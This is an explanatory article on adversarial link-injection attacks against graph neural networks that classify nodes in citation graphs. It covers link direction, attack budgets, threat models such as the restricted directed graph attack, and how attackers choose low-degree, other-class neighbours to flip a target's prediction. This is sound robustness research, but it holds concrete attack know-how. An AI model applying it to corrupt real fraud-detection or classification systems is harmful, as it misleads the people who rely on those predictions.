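# Link-injection attacks on graph neural networks for node classification, and how link budgets and link direction change their effect

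## Node classification on graphs and what link direction means

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of objects (nodes) and the links between them. A common task is node classification, which means assigning each node to one of a fixed set of classes. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) lists fraud detection and the classification of scientific papers among the uses of node classification. The model uses a node's own attributes and information from the nodes linked to it. Using neighbours usually raises accuracy, but it also lets someone mislead the classifier by adding a few links. Which links would mislead it depends on how the model treats link direction.

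### Papers, citations and classes

In a citation graph, for example, each node is a research paper, each link runs from a citing paper to the one it cites, and the class is the paper's subject area. Each paper also has features, usually a record of which words its abstract contains. Only a few papers have subject labels, and the model predicts the rest. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on just 20 labelled papers per class but gave the model the features and citations of all the papers.

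The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, with A_ij = 1 if there is a link from node i to node j and 0 otherwise. Such a link is an out-link of i and an in-link of j. The sum of row i is the out-degree of i, which in a citation graph is the number of other papers in the collection that paper i cites. The sum of column i is the in-degree of i, the number of other papers in the collection that cite it.

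Two citation graphs, Cora-ML and Citeseer, recur throughout the research on attacks. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Trust in Directed Graphs*, a study of attacks and link direction whose current text dates from 2026, describe them as the two most widely used datasets in the literature. Zhang, He and colleagues (2021), in *MagNet*, give these sizes:

| | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
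| Papers | 2,995 | 3,312 |
| Links | 8,416 | 4,715 |
| Links with no link back | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| Classes | 7 | 6 |
| Features per paper | 2,879 | 3,703 |

Both graphs are sparse. The average paper has 2.8 out-links and 2.8 in-links in Cora-ML, and 1.4 of each in Citeseer, so a single extra link can greatly change a paper's surroundings. Versions of the datasets differ. In *Predict then Propagate*, Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) kept only the largest connected part of each graph, which left 2,810 papers in Cora-ML and 2,110 in Citeseer. Kipf and Welling used Cora, a different graph from Cora-ML, with 2,708 papers. Accuracy figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the dataset names match.

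### Message passing

Most graph neural networks use message passing, which computes a node's representation, a list of numbers, from the representations of the nodes linked to it. *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (2023) divides message passing into three steps. The model sends each node's current representation to its neighbours, pools what arrives at each node, and combines the pooled result with the node's old representation to produce a new one. These steps make up one layer. A second layer repeats them, so each node's representation also draws on nodes two links away.

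The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the standard example. One layer computes

H′ = σ(N H W).

Here H has one row per node, which in the first layer holds the node's features. W is a matrix of weights, the same for all nodes, and training sets its values. The function σ acts on each entry separately, typically by replacing negative numbers with zero. The links enter only through N. Its entry N_ij equals 1/√(d_i d_j) if i and j are linked or are the same node, and 0 otherwise, where d_i is the number of nodes linked to i, plus one for i itself. For a single node the layer is thus a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours:

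h′_i = σ( Σ_j h_j W / √(d_i d_j) ).

The divisor matters for attacks because it gives a neighbour more weight when either the receiving node or the neighbour has few links. Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers and turned the final scores into class probabilities.

APPNP, a model by Klicpera and colleagues, separates prediction from message passing. A neural network first predicts class scores H for each node from its own features. APPNP then spreads these scores over the graph by repeating Z ← (1 − α) N Z + αH, starting from Z = H. This is personalised PageRank, which models a random walker that follows links but jumps back to the starting node with probability α at each step, so nearby nodes count most.

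A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is an ordinary neural network that classifies each node from its own features and ignores the links, so changing the links cannot alter its predictions once it is trained. A graph model must therefore beat the MLP's accuracy to justify using the graph.

Hou and colleagues measured all three models without an attack. On Cora-ML the MLP classified 73.5% of nodes correctly, the GCN 89.5% and APPNP 90.5%. On Citeseer the figures were 49.0%, 59.0% and 72.0%. The links therefore add 16 percentage points to the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML and 10 on Citeseer, and an attack that lowers its accuracy by more than that makes it less accurate than a model that doesn't use the graph. These measurements are fairly rough. The robustness tests used 20 random nodes in each of ten random splits of the data, or 200 predictions per figure, and the reported spread was about 5 to 9 points.

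### What symmetrisation does

The matrix N in the GCN is the same whichever way a link points. To apply the model to a citation graph, Kipf and Welling treated citations as undirected. This step, called symmetrisation, treats every directed link as if it ran both ways. One version sets an entry to 1 if there is a link in either direction. Another takes the average (A + Aᵀ)/2, where Aᵀ, the transpose, is A with every link reversed, so a one-way link has half the weight of a mutual one.

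Suppose paper P cites paper Q, and paper R cites P. With the papers in the order P, Q, R, the rows of A are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). After symmetrisation of the first kind, they are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The new matrix no longer shows which paper P cites and which cites P, or the order in which they were published. Tong, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Directed Graph Convolutional Network*, point out that later articles can cite earlier ones but not the reverse, and that the undirected graph loses this restriction.

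Now give each paper a score based on its text alone. Q is plainly about machine learning and scores +1, R is plainly about databases and scores −1, and P could be either and scores 0. A simple model might average P's score with those of its neighbours, in one of three ways:

| Links used | Papers in the average for P | New score for P |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrised links | P, Q, R | 0 |
| Out-links only | P, Q | +0.5 |
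| In-links only | P, R | −0.5 |

The texts and citations are identical in all three rows, yet P comes out as undecided, as machine learning or as databases.

Symmetrisation became standard partly for mathematical reasons. Rossi, Charpentier and colleagues (2023), in *Edge Directionality Improves Learning on Heterophilic Graphs*, trace it to early "spectral" networks, which needed a symmetric matrix so that its eigenvectors could serve as the waves in a Fourier transform. Message passing does not need a symmetric matrix, but researchers kept symmetrising because it also improved accuracy on the citation graphs they used as benchmarks.

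Treating links as undirected raises accuracy, though the size of the gain varies. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the symmetrised matrix in a GCN with a directed one, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.6% on Cora-ML and from 66.0% to 60.5% on Citeseer. When Hou and colleagues restricted a GCN to out-links, accuracy on Cora-ML fell by only 3 points, from 89.5% to 86.5%. They trained on a tenth of the nodes, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained on 20 per class. The 3-point difference is also uncertain because Hou and colleagues used small test samples.

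One reason for the loss is that paths along citations soon end. *DiRW* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) started random walks from every node of four directed graphs and found that the share of unbroken walks dropped sharply after five steps, because many walks had reached a node with no out-links. Q in the example above is such a node, so a model limited to out-links can use only Q's own text to classify it.

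In-links are also good evidence of a paper's subject. Rossi and colleagues found that on Cora-ML, a node shares its class with an average of 80.8% of its out-link neighbours and 83.3% of its in-link neighbours. Any case for trusting out-links more on this graph therefore has to rest on who can create each kind of link, since out-links are not better evidence of the class when nobody is attacking. On other graphs, where neighbours tend to belong to different classes, Rossi and colleagues report that handling the two directions separately improves accuracy without an attack by 10% to 15%.

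### Which end of the link counts

There is no agreed convention for which link direction a model should use if it uses only one. Averaging over out-links multiplies the node representations by D⁻¹A, where A is the adjacency matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of out-degrees. For each paper, multiplying by A adds up the representations of the papers it cites, and D⁻¹ divides the sum by their number. The division fails for a paper that cites nothing, which is one reason to link each node to itself. Averaging over in-links uses Aᵀ and the in-degrees in the same way.

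Hou and colleagues use D⁻¹A for their one-directional models, as do Bojchevski and Günnemann, whose PageRank walker leaves each node by its out-links. In *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs*, by contrast, the standard model passes messages in the direction of each link, so a node collects from its in-links. PyTorch Geometric, a popular library for graph networks, also follows this second convention by default, with the flow set to "source_to_target" in *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*.

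The notation is not reliable either. *Scale-aware Message Passing For Graph Node Classification* (2024) states that a model needs Aᵀ to learn from out-neighbours, citing Rossi and colleagues, whose equations actually pair out-neighbours with A. Rebuilding an out-link model in PyTorch Geometric without changing the default would produce an in-link model. Rossi and colleagues also found that the library's loading routine made Cora-ML and a version of Citeseer undirected, with no option to keep the directed graph.

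The model's convention for link direction determines which links an attacker can use. Suppose the attacker wants to change the predicted class of a paper P, the target node. If the model averages over in-links, the attacker only needs to write a new paper that cites P. If it averages over out-links, that citation has no effect on P, and the attacker must alter P's own reference list or, in a model with two layers, the reference list of a paper that P cites. If the model symmetrises the links, a link in either direction works. The difference matters because the two kinds of link are not equally easy to forge. Hou and colleagues argue that fake followers are easy to create on a social network, whereas changing whom a user follows generally means breaking into the account.

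### Networks built for directed graphs

Some networks keep direction without giving up either kind of link. Three of them serve as points of comparison in the work on attacks.

DGCN, from Tong and colleagues, uses three symmetric matrices in parallel. In a citation graph, the first contains the links with their direction removed, the second connects papers cited by the same paper, and the third connects papers that cite the same work. Keeping the last two separate preserves information about direction, because being cited together and citing the same work are different relations.

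*Digraph Inception Convolutional Networks* (Tong, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a second paper by largely the same group, introduces DiGCN. The method weights each link according to how often a PageRank walker, following links in their own direction, visits the nodes at either end of that link. It then averages the resulting matrix with its transpose. A smaller jump probability α for the walker preserves more of the links' direction, and as α approaches 1 the method becomes plain symmetrisation of the walker's step probabilities.

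MagNet, from Zhang and colleagues, stores link direction in a matrix of complex numbers. The size of an entry shows whether two nodes are linked, and its angle shows which way the link points. A parameter q sets how strongly direction affects the entries. At q = 0.25, a one-way link has the entry i/2 in the forward direction and −i/2 in the backward direction. Setting q = 0 is the same as symmetrisation, which discards direction. When Zhang and colleagues chose q by its accuracy on held-out nodes, the best value for classifying papers was 0 on both Cora-ML and Citeseer.

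All three networks encode direction but still use in-links. DGCN includes them in its symmetrised matrix, DiGCN includes them through the transpose, and MagNet combines in-neighbours with out-neighbours. A citation that an attacker points at P therefore contributes to P's representation in all three.

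## Threat models: who can add which links, and how many

A threat model states what an attacker wants, what they know and what they can change. Claims about robustness mean little without one, because an attacker who may rewrite the whole graph can defeat almost any model that uses it. Most published attacks treat links as undirected and let the attacker change any of them, up to some limit. Hou and colleagues argue that this gives attackers control over whom their victims link to, which they rarely have in practice.

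### Goal, timing and knowledge

Some attackers want to change the class of one particular node, and others want to lower accuracy across the graph. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) calls an attack on chosen nodes an integrity attack and an attack on overall performance an availability attack, though "targeted" and "untargeted" are more common names. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) studies targeted attacks because they are often harder to detect in real systems.

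In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to reduce the target node's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin falls below zero, the model misclassifies the node. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to reduce the sum of the margins of many nodes, using one link budget for all of them.

Sun and colleagues use a single formula for attacks made before and after training. The attacker picks a changed graph G̃ that maximises the loss of the model f, whose weights θ* come from training. If training used the original graph, this is an evasion attack. If training uses G̃, it is a poisoning attack, and the attacker has to anticipate how the changed links will alter the weights. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, consider poisoning more realistic for node classification.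 The model sees the whole graph during training, including the nodes it will later classify, so a changed graph normally means a retrained model. Hou and colleagues mainly run evasion attacks.

Poisoning attacks are harder to compute than evasion attacks, but they aren't weaker. Ngo and colleagues ran seven attacks against a GCN on the Cora citation graph, changing one link per target. All seven caused more errors when the model was retrained on the changed graph. Under Nettack, an attack by Zügner and colleagues, the model misclassified 29.6% of targets with evasion and 33.5% with poisoning. The other gaps were also small, from 0.7 to 4.8 percentage points.

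Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights as well as the graph, the features and the labels. A grey-box attacker has only some of this. Ngo and colleagues define it as an attacker with the training data and labels, which are enough to train a substitute model. "Black-box" has no settled meaning, as *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) points out. Sun and colleagues use it for an attacker who can query the model on some samples, while Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, use it for one who sees the graph and the features but not the model's predictions.

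### Transfer and adaptive attacks

An attacker without the weights can still mount a transfer attack by training a substitute model, working out which links would fool it, and changing those links in the real graph. The substitute can be quite crude. Zügner and colleagues used a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function between the layers, which reduces the class scores to N²XW, where X holds the node features and W is one matrix of weights. The links they chose on this model also fooled an ordinary GCN and two other kinds of model.

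An adaptive attack is computed on the model it is used against, including its defence, whereas a transfer attack is computed on a substitute. The difference matters most when testing a defence. If the substitute is a GCN that uses links in both directions, the attack will mostly consist of links that influence such a GCN. A defended model that gives those links little weight will do well, even though the attack has not targeted the links it relies on. Hou and colleagues saw this with a GCN restricted to out-links, which had an accuracy of 86.5% on Cora-ML under a transfer attack but only 10.5% under an adaptive attack with the same budget.

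Ngo and colleagues mostly leave out adaptive attacks, which are built to defeat a particular defence. Their benchmark is meant to reflect practice, where neither side knows the other's method. That fairly describes many attackers, but a defence that works only while it stays secret is fragile, and it takes an adaptive attack to expose this. Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on the defence's worst-case accuracy, since a better search might find more damaging links.

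### An attack as a matrix of flips

Any change to a graph's links can be written as a matrix P with the same shape as the adjacency matrix A. An entry P_ij = 1 means that the attacker flips the link from i to j, adding it if it is absent and deleting it if it is present. An entry of 0 leaves things as they are. The attacked graph is then

Ã = A + (11ᵀ − 2A) ⊙ P.

Here 1 is a column of ones, so 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The bracket equals +1 where there is no link and −1 where there is one, which is the change needed to add or remove that link.

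In a three-node example, node 1 links to node 2, and node 3 links to node 1. The attacker adds a link from node 2 to node 1 and deletes the link from node 3 to node 1.

| Row | A | 11ᵀ − 2A | P | Ã |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Node 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Node 3 | 1, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The size of the attack is the number of ones in P, written ‖P‖₀, which is 2 here. Both ones are in column 1 because both flips change in-links of node 1. They are in rows 2 and 3 because those links start at nodes 2 and 3.

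The matrix P need not be symmetric, so an attacker can add a link in one direction without adding its reverse. Cora-ML could contain almost nine million directed links but has fewer than ten thousand, so nearly every flip available to an attacker adds a link.

### Counting the budget

The simplest budget is a fixed total, ‖P‖₀ ≤ Δ. For node classification, *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018) allowed only one link deletion, within two links of the target, on the grounds that nodes in these graphs have few links and deleting two or more would no longer be a small modification.

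A fixed total allows the same number of changes for a paper with two links as for one with two hundred, although well-connected nodes are usually harder to attack. Zügner and colleagues therefore allow as many changes as the target has links, plus two. That is 300% of the links of a node with one link, and 102% for a node with a hundred. Hou and colleagues set the budget as a percentage of the target's in-links and out-links combined, from 5% to 100%. The average paper has 5.6 links in Cora-ML and 2.8 in Citeseer, so a 100% budget is typically only a few links. For a node with fewer than twenty links, a 5% budget is less than one link, so whether the attacker can add any depends on how the fraction is rounded.

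A local budget sets a separate limit for each node, here on changes to its outgoing links. Row i of the flip matrix may contain at most b_i ones. This fits a platform that restricts how many accounts each user can follow in a day. But it doesn't limit the number of ones in a column, so a thousand accounts can all start following the same person under a local budget of 1.

Some authors also restrict what the changed graph may look like. Zügner and colleagues accept a change only if the old and new distributions of node degrees barely differ under a statistical test. *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) pursues the same aim through rewiring, which deletes the link between a node and one of its neighbours, then links the node to one of its neighbours' neighbours. This keeps the number of links and the total degree unchanged.

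One study of rewiring attacks counts each rewiring as a single action and allows K = p|E| of them, where |E| is the number of links and p is a chosen fraction. In the flip matrix, a rewiring is one deletion plus one addition, so a budget of K rewirings equals 2K flips. The study's experiments classify whole graphs, but the same conversion applies to node classification. Suppose an account stops following one person and follows the target instead. It still follows the same number of accounts, which makes the change less conspicuous, but under a flip budget the attacker has used two flips to give the target one new in-link.

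### Two directions for the price of one

Zügner and colleagues work with undirected graphs and count changes over pairs of nodes with u < v, so each pair counts once. They note that each change alters two entries of the adjacency matrix, a_uv and a_vu. If the same rule is applied to a graph whose links have a direction, an attacker who adds a link from another node to the target also adds the reverse link, and the two count as one change.

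Ngo and colleagues define links as directed but use the same sum over u < v. Read literally, the formula omits any link from a higher-numbered node to a lower-numbered one, so changes to such links would not count toward the budget. The formula makes sense only if both directions always change together.

The table shows what different rules allow against a target with two in-links and two out-links, and so four different neighbors, if the attacker uses the whole budget on links.

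| Rule | Allowance | Directed links that can change |
|---|---|---|
| One undirected change (Ngo and colleagues) | 1 pair | 2 |
| Degree plus two (Zügner and colleagues) | 6 pairs | 12 |
| One undirected rewiring (Ma, Wang and colleagues) | 2 pairs | 4 |
| 50% of degree (Hou and colleagues) | 2 links | 2 |
| 100% of degree (Hou and colleagues) | 4 links | 4 |

An undirected attack adds each link in both directions. When links are added, the second direction hardly matters for a model that symmetrises its input. It matters a great deal for a model that uses only out-links. An undirected attack would make such a model look weak by giving the attacker a link from the target that the target never created.

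Deleting links differs from adding them when two nodes link to each other. Deleting one direction leaves the pair connected after the usual symmetrisation, so the attacker must delete both to separate them. If the budget counts undirected edges, the two deletions count as one.

### Earlier limits on who can be changed

Researchers limited which nodes an attacker could access before they studied link direction. Zügner and colleagues distinguished the target from a set 𝒜 of nodes that the attacker can manipulate. The attacker can change a link only if at least one of its ends is in 𝒜. They call the attack direct when the target is the only member of 𝒜, and an influencer attack when the target is outside 𝒜. Their example of an influencer attack is a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the predicted class of another account that he does not control.

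In the tests, the influencer attack used five randomly chosen neighbours of the target and was much weaker than the direct attack. A GCN trained on Cora-ML after influencer attacks still classified 67% of the targets correctly, compared with 1% after direct attacks and 90% with no attack. On Citeseer the figures were 62%, 2% and 88%. Influencer attacks also required more knowledge of the graph. A direct attack did significant damage when the attacker saw only the 10% of the graph nearest the target, whereas the influencer attack needed about 75%.

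The "at least one end" condition is permissive because the graph is undirected. As written, it lets an attacker node link itself to the target, which also links the target back to the attacker node.

Ma, Ding and Mei restricted access in another way. In their view, an attacker typically has a few bot accounts and is unlikely to take over a celebrity's. They let the attacker change at most r nodes, each with no more than m links, and limit how much each node can change. In their experiments, they altered only node features, not links, and set r to 1% of the graph's nodes. The attack was weaker when more of the nodes with the most links were off limits. On Cora, it lowered a GCN's accuracy from 85.6% to 78.5% with the top 10% off limits, and to 80.7% with the top 30% off limits. In a seven-layer network, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 52.7% and 59.1%, respectively.

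A cap on undirected degree is a rough way to tell bots from celebrities because it counts in-links and out-links the same way. A celebrity has many in-links, while a bot that follows thousands of people has many out-links.

### The restricted directed graph attack

Hou and colleagues build the restriction into the direction of the links. Their restricted directed graph attack, or RDGA, adds a mask M to the flip formula:

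Ã = A + (11ᵀ − 2A) ⊙ (P ⊙ M).

Let T be the set of protected nodes, normally the targets. The mask has M_ij = 0 for every i in T and every j, and M_ij = 1 everywhere else. Multiplying by M cancels any flip in a protected node's row, so the attacker can't change that node's out-links. The attacker looks for the P that does the most damage subject to ‖P ⊙ M‖₀ ≤ Δ, with the model's weights already trained on the clean graph. Only flips where M_ij = 1 count towards the budget Δ, and each direction of a link counts separately.

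With one target in Cora-ML, the mask blocks changes to only one of the adjacency matrix's 2,995 rows, the one holding the target's out-links. The attacker may still add or delete the target's in-links and change links between any two other nodes. RDGA thus includes every indirect attack, which changes links of other nodes that influence the target, and also allows linking to the target directly. An optimal RDGA is therefore at least as strong as an optimal indirect attack with the same budget, and Hou and colleagues measured lower accuracy under RDGA when they compared the two.

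The threat model also has two variants. In the global version, where the attacker aims to lower overall accuracy, the mask protects the out-links of all test nodes. In the partly masked version, the attacker can also change some of the target's out-links. The masking rate runs from 100% (full protection) down to 0% (an unrestricted directed attack). If the rate applies to each possible link separately, even a 90% rate leaves about 300 possible out-links from a Cora-ML paper open to the attacker, who needs only a few good ones.

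In arguing for RDGA, Hou and colleagues point out that a stranger can cite a paper, link to a web page or pay an account without the target's cooperation, just as a fake follower can follow a user. Each of these actions adds an in-link to the target. Changing the target's out-links generally requires access to its account, and security systems may detect the break-in. They conclude that a realistic attacker can add many in-links to a target but few or no out-links.

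### Where the argument fails

The argument assumes that the target is a victim, but the target node often belongs to the attacker. Sun and colleagues give the example of credit prediction, where a person can disguise himself by adding friendships with others. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes the same behaviour in fraud detection, where adversaries connect to legitimate nodes to hide among them. These attackers control the target's out-links, which RDGA protects. They can follow or pay reputable accounts at will, but they cannot easily make reputable accounts follow or pay them. A suitable mask would let the attacker change the target's out-links but not those of honest nodes, which would make in-links the more trustworthy evidence. The defence by Hou and colleagues has a setting that gives in-links more weight, but their definition of RDGA does not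 cover this case.

Attackers can also persuade victims to create links themselves, without stealing a password. Some users follow back whoever follows them, a reviewer can ask an author to add a citation, and a scam can trick someone into sending a payment. The partly masked version is a reasonable way to represent such cases, although the right masking rate would differ between networks.

RDGA also gives the attacker too much power in one respect. It rules out changes to the target's out-links because they require the target's account, yet it allows changes to the out-links of every other node. To add links from people the target follows to a new account, the attacker would need those people's accounts too, and they may be celebrities. Deleting one of the target's in-links would require a genuine follower to unfollow. The same reasoning supports letting the attacker change only the out-links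 of nodes they own or have hijacked.

In citation graphs, an attacker may not have even that power. A published paper's reference list doesn't normally change, so a new citation of an old paper has to come from a new paper. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) raises a similar objection to attacks on existing links. It argues that attackers have limited access to the nodes involved, and adds new nodes instead. The links RDGA adds between existing papers in Cora-ML are best seen as a stand-in for spam in a network where old accounts can form new links.

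Zügner and colleagues let a link change if either end is in the attacker set 𝒜. The narrower, directed threat model requires the link's source to be in 𝒜, so the attacker has a budget of out-links from those nodes. Any link in that budget that points to a target outside 𝒜 is an in-link for that target.

The number of attacker nodes limits how many in-links a single target can gain, because each attacker node can link to it only once. Five attacker nodes with ten new out-links each can add 50 links in total, but at most five of them can go to the same target. The remaining 45 can go to other targets or to nodes that influence this one. Adding attacker nodes therefore helps an attack on a single target more than raising the number of links per node.

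Under this narrower model, a two-layer network that averages only over out-links is protected against evasion attacks if the attacker controls neither the target nor any node it links to. Forged in-links then cannot change the prediction, however many the attacker adds. Hijacking one account that the target follows removes this protection, and RDGA in effect assumes that the attacker can hijack any of them.

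## How added links change the prediction for one node

When a model treats every link as two-way, each link an attacker points at the target adds a neighbour to the target's average. How far this moves the prediction depends on the new neighbour and on the neighbours the target already has.

### Counting the links an attacker needs

Suppose a target node has three out-links and two in-links. All five neighbours score +1, where a positive score favours the right class and a negative score favours a wrong one. The model treats every link as two-way and averages the neighbours' scores. For simplicity, the average leaves out the target's own score.

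The attacker now adds b in-links from nodes that score −1. The total falls from 5 to 5 − b while the number of neighbours rises to 5 + b, so the average becomes

(5 − b)/(5 + b).

Five added links give a tie at zero, so the attacker needs six to flip the prediction. If the added neighbours score −3, the average is

(5 − 3b)/(5 + b),

and two links suffice.

| Links added | Average if the new neighbours score −1 | Average if they score −3 |
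|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| 2 | +0.43 | −0.14 |
| 3 | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| 4 | +0.11 | −0.78 |
| 5 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 6 | −0.09 | −1.18 |

The target has five links, so adding six requires a relative budget of 120% and adding two requires 40%. An attacker with a 100% budget would fail with the first kind of neighbour and succeed easily with the second. The choice of neighbour therefore matters as much as the number of links.

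Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, attacked classifiers that use node embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from random walks on the graph. They targeted each node of a Cora citation graph and allowed three more changes than the node had links. Carefully chosen changes caused errors on 77.9% of nodes, compared with 33.6% for random changes.

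The example generalises. If the target has n neighbours with an average score of m, and the attacker adds b neighbours that each score −s, the new average is (nm − bs)/(n + b). The divisor is always positive, so the prediction flips when

b > nm/s.

In *ATEX-CF*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a model that adds up the contributions of a node's neighbours without dividing by their number. If each new link lowers the score by at least γ, the number of links the attacker needs is at most the margin divided by γ, rounded up. They count a tie as a flip, so their rule gives five links instead of six in the first case above. The result requires the graph to contain enough nodes that would each lower the score by at least γ when linked, and some graphs may have none.

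### The target's degree and margin

The product nm is the total support the neighbours give to the right class. It can be small because the target has few neighbours or because their scores partly cancel out. If two of the five original neighbours had scored −1, the total would be 1 instead of 5. The attacker would then need only two more neighbours at −1, or one at −3. This is why Ngo and colleagues describe nodes with a small margin as more susceptible to attack.

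With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own version of this sum, and the attacker needs only one wrong class to score higher than the right one.

An added link has less effect on a target with a higher degree (number of links in either direction), because it moves the average by (m + s)/(n + 1). If a target has twenty neighbours at +1, making the average negative takes 21 added neighbours at −1, or seven at −3. Experiments confirm that a fixed number of changes has less effect on high-degree nodes.

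Under a relative budget, most of this protection disappears because the attacker can add more links to the nodes that need more. Dividing both sides of the rule by n gives b/n > m/s, where the threshold m/s doesn't contain the degree. With added neighbours at −3, the attacker must add links equal to 40% of the target's existing links when it has five and 35% when it has twenty. The percentages differ only because the number of added links is rounded up to a whole number.

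### How a GCN weights a new neighbour

A GCN gives neighbour v the weight 1/√(d_u d_v) in the sum for target u, where d is a node's degree, counting the node itself as one neighbour. Adding a link between u and v raises both degrees by one.

The factor 1/√d_u is the same for all the neighbours of u, so it cannot change the sign of their sum, but 1/√d_v can, because it gives more weight to neighbours with fewer links. Suppose the five original neighbours have four links each, so that d_v = 5. Before multiplying by 1/√d_u, they contribute 5/√5, or about 2.24, in total. The table shows how many neighbours at −1 the attacker needs in this case, again leaving out the target's own score.

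| Links the new neighbour had before | d_v after the attack | Contribution of each | Links needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.58 | 4 |
| 19 | 21 | −0.22 | 11 |

With equal weights the answer was six. A paper with few links is therefore more useful to an attacker than a paper with many links and the same score, because the GCN divides each paper's influence by the square root of its degree. This difference comes from the GCN's symmetric normalisation. A model that multiplies by D⁻¹A gives all of a node's out-neighbours the same weight in a layer, however many links they have.

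Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, analyse a one-layer GCN in which the target's original neighbours share its class. They show that low-degree targets are easier to attack and that low-degree neighbours do more damage. They then score each possible new link by multiplying its weight by the dissimilarity of the two nodes:

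noise(u, v) = dissimilarity(u, v) / √(d_u d_v).

Here the degrees include the new link. The dissimilarity is −Σ_i p_u(i) log p_v(i), where p_u(i) is the probability a GCN assigns to class i for node u. It is large when the GCN gives v a very low probability of being in the class it predicts for u.

Fang and colleagues used this score to narrow down the candidate links for two attacks on 1,000 targets in each of three citation graphs. In Cora, the neighbours that the attacks selected had an average degree of 1.7 to 1.9, compared with 4.1 for the whole graph. In Pubmed, a larger graph of medical papers, the figures were about 1.2 and 4.5. In each graph, at most 1% of the selected neighbours shared the target's class. These figures partly reflect the method, because the attacks considered only links with a high noise score, which favours dissimilar neighbours of low degree.

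Better evidence for the role of degree comes from Nettack, which does not filter links by this score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, ran it on a Facebook network whose members have 77 links on average. Nearly all the neighbours Nettack chose had only one or two links, and none had more than five.

The best new neighbour can come from a class other than the one the model ranks second for the target. In the Cora attacks by Fang and colleagues, about 31% of the selected neighbours belonged to the second-ranked class and the rest to other wrong classes. A neighbour with a strong score for a third class may lower the margin more than one with a weak score for the second-ranked class.

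### Why attackers add links between classes

In a citation graph such as Cora-ML, most of a node's neighbours share its class, so a model trained on the graph learns to use their features as evidence of the node's class. A new link from a node of the same class therefore usually supports the correct prediction. An attacker who wants to lower the margin will mostly add links from nodes of other classes, because their features supply false evidence.

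Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for an evasion attack that makes one change. Their model has two linear layers, Z = M²XW, where M averages each node with its neighbours. Let C be the number of classes, and h the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its class. The theorem requires that:

- each node's features are a signal for its class plus a uniform background, with the same strength of signal for all nodes;
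- h is the same for every node, and the remaining neighbours are spread evenly over the other classes;
- the training set contains every class, and the nodes around the training nodes and the target all have the same degree d;
- the model correctly classifies the node at the other end of the changed link;
- h is at least 1/C.

Under these conditions, the target's margin falls only if the attacker adds a link or two-link path to a node of another class, or removes one to a node of the same class. Changing one of the target's own links lowers the margin more than changing a link further away, which agrees with Zügner and colleagues' finding that influencer attacks are weak.

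The last condition is easy to meet. If links ignored class and all classes were the same size, h would be 1/C, which is 14% for seven classes. In the Cora graph that Zhu and colleagues used, 80% of links join papers of the same class. The conditions on features and degrees are much less realistic, so the team also tested the prediction on real graphs, allowing Nettack one change per target. Every successful attack on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed made the target's neighbourhood more mixed.

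Many links between classes do little harm. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) reports a test that added 5% more links to Citeseer, all between classes. Accuracy fell only from 68.4% to 67.6%. The paper's percentages imply about 230 added links in a graph of more than 3,000 nodes, so most nodes gained no new neighbour. Links between classes do the most damage when the attacker aims several at one target or picks each one for its effect.

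### When neighbours usually belong to different classes

In some graphs, most links join nodes of different classes. A model trained on such a graph can learn that a node's neighbours tend not to share its class, so adding a neighbour from the same class may make the model less likely to predict the node's class correctly.

A second theorem by Zhu and colleagues gives the conditions for this reversal in the same simplified model. Both ends of the changed link need a high enough degree. If the target's degree d is at most C − 2, making the neighbourhood more mixed is still the only way to lower the margin. If d is higher, the answer depends on d_a, the degree of the node at the other end. The reversal requires

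d_a ≥ (d + 2)(C − 1)/(d − C + 2)

and also a value of h below

[d_a(d − C + 2) − (d + 2)(C − 1)] / [(d + 1) C d_a].

With five classes and a target of degree ten, the reversal requires the other node to have at least seven links. If it has twenty, h must be below 8.4%, so none of the target's ten neighbours can share its class. Even in a five-class patent graph that Zhu and colleagues chose for its mixed links, h is 13.4%, above that limit. An attacker can also avoid the reversal by choosing new neighbours of low degree, as Nettack did.

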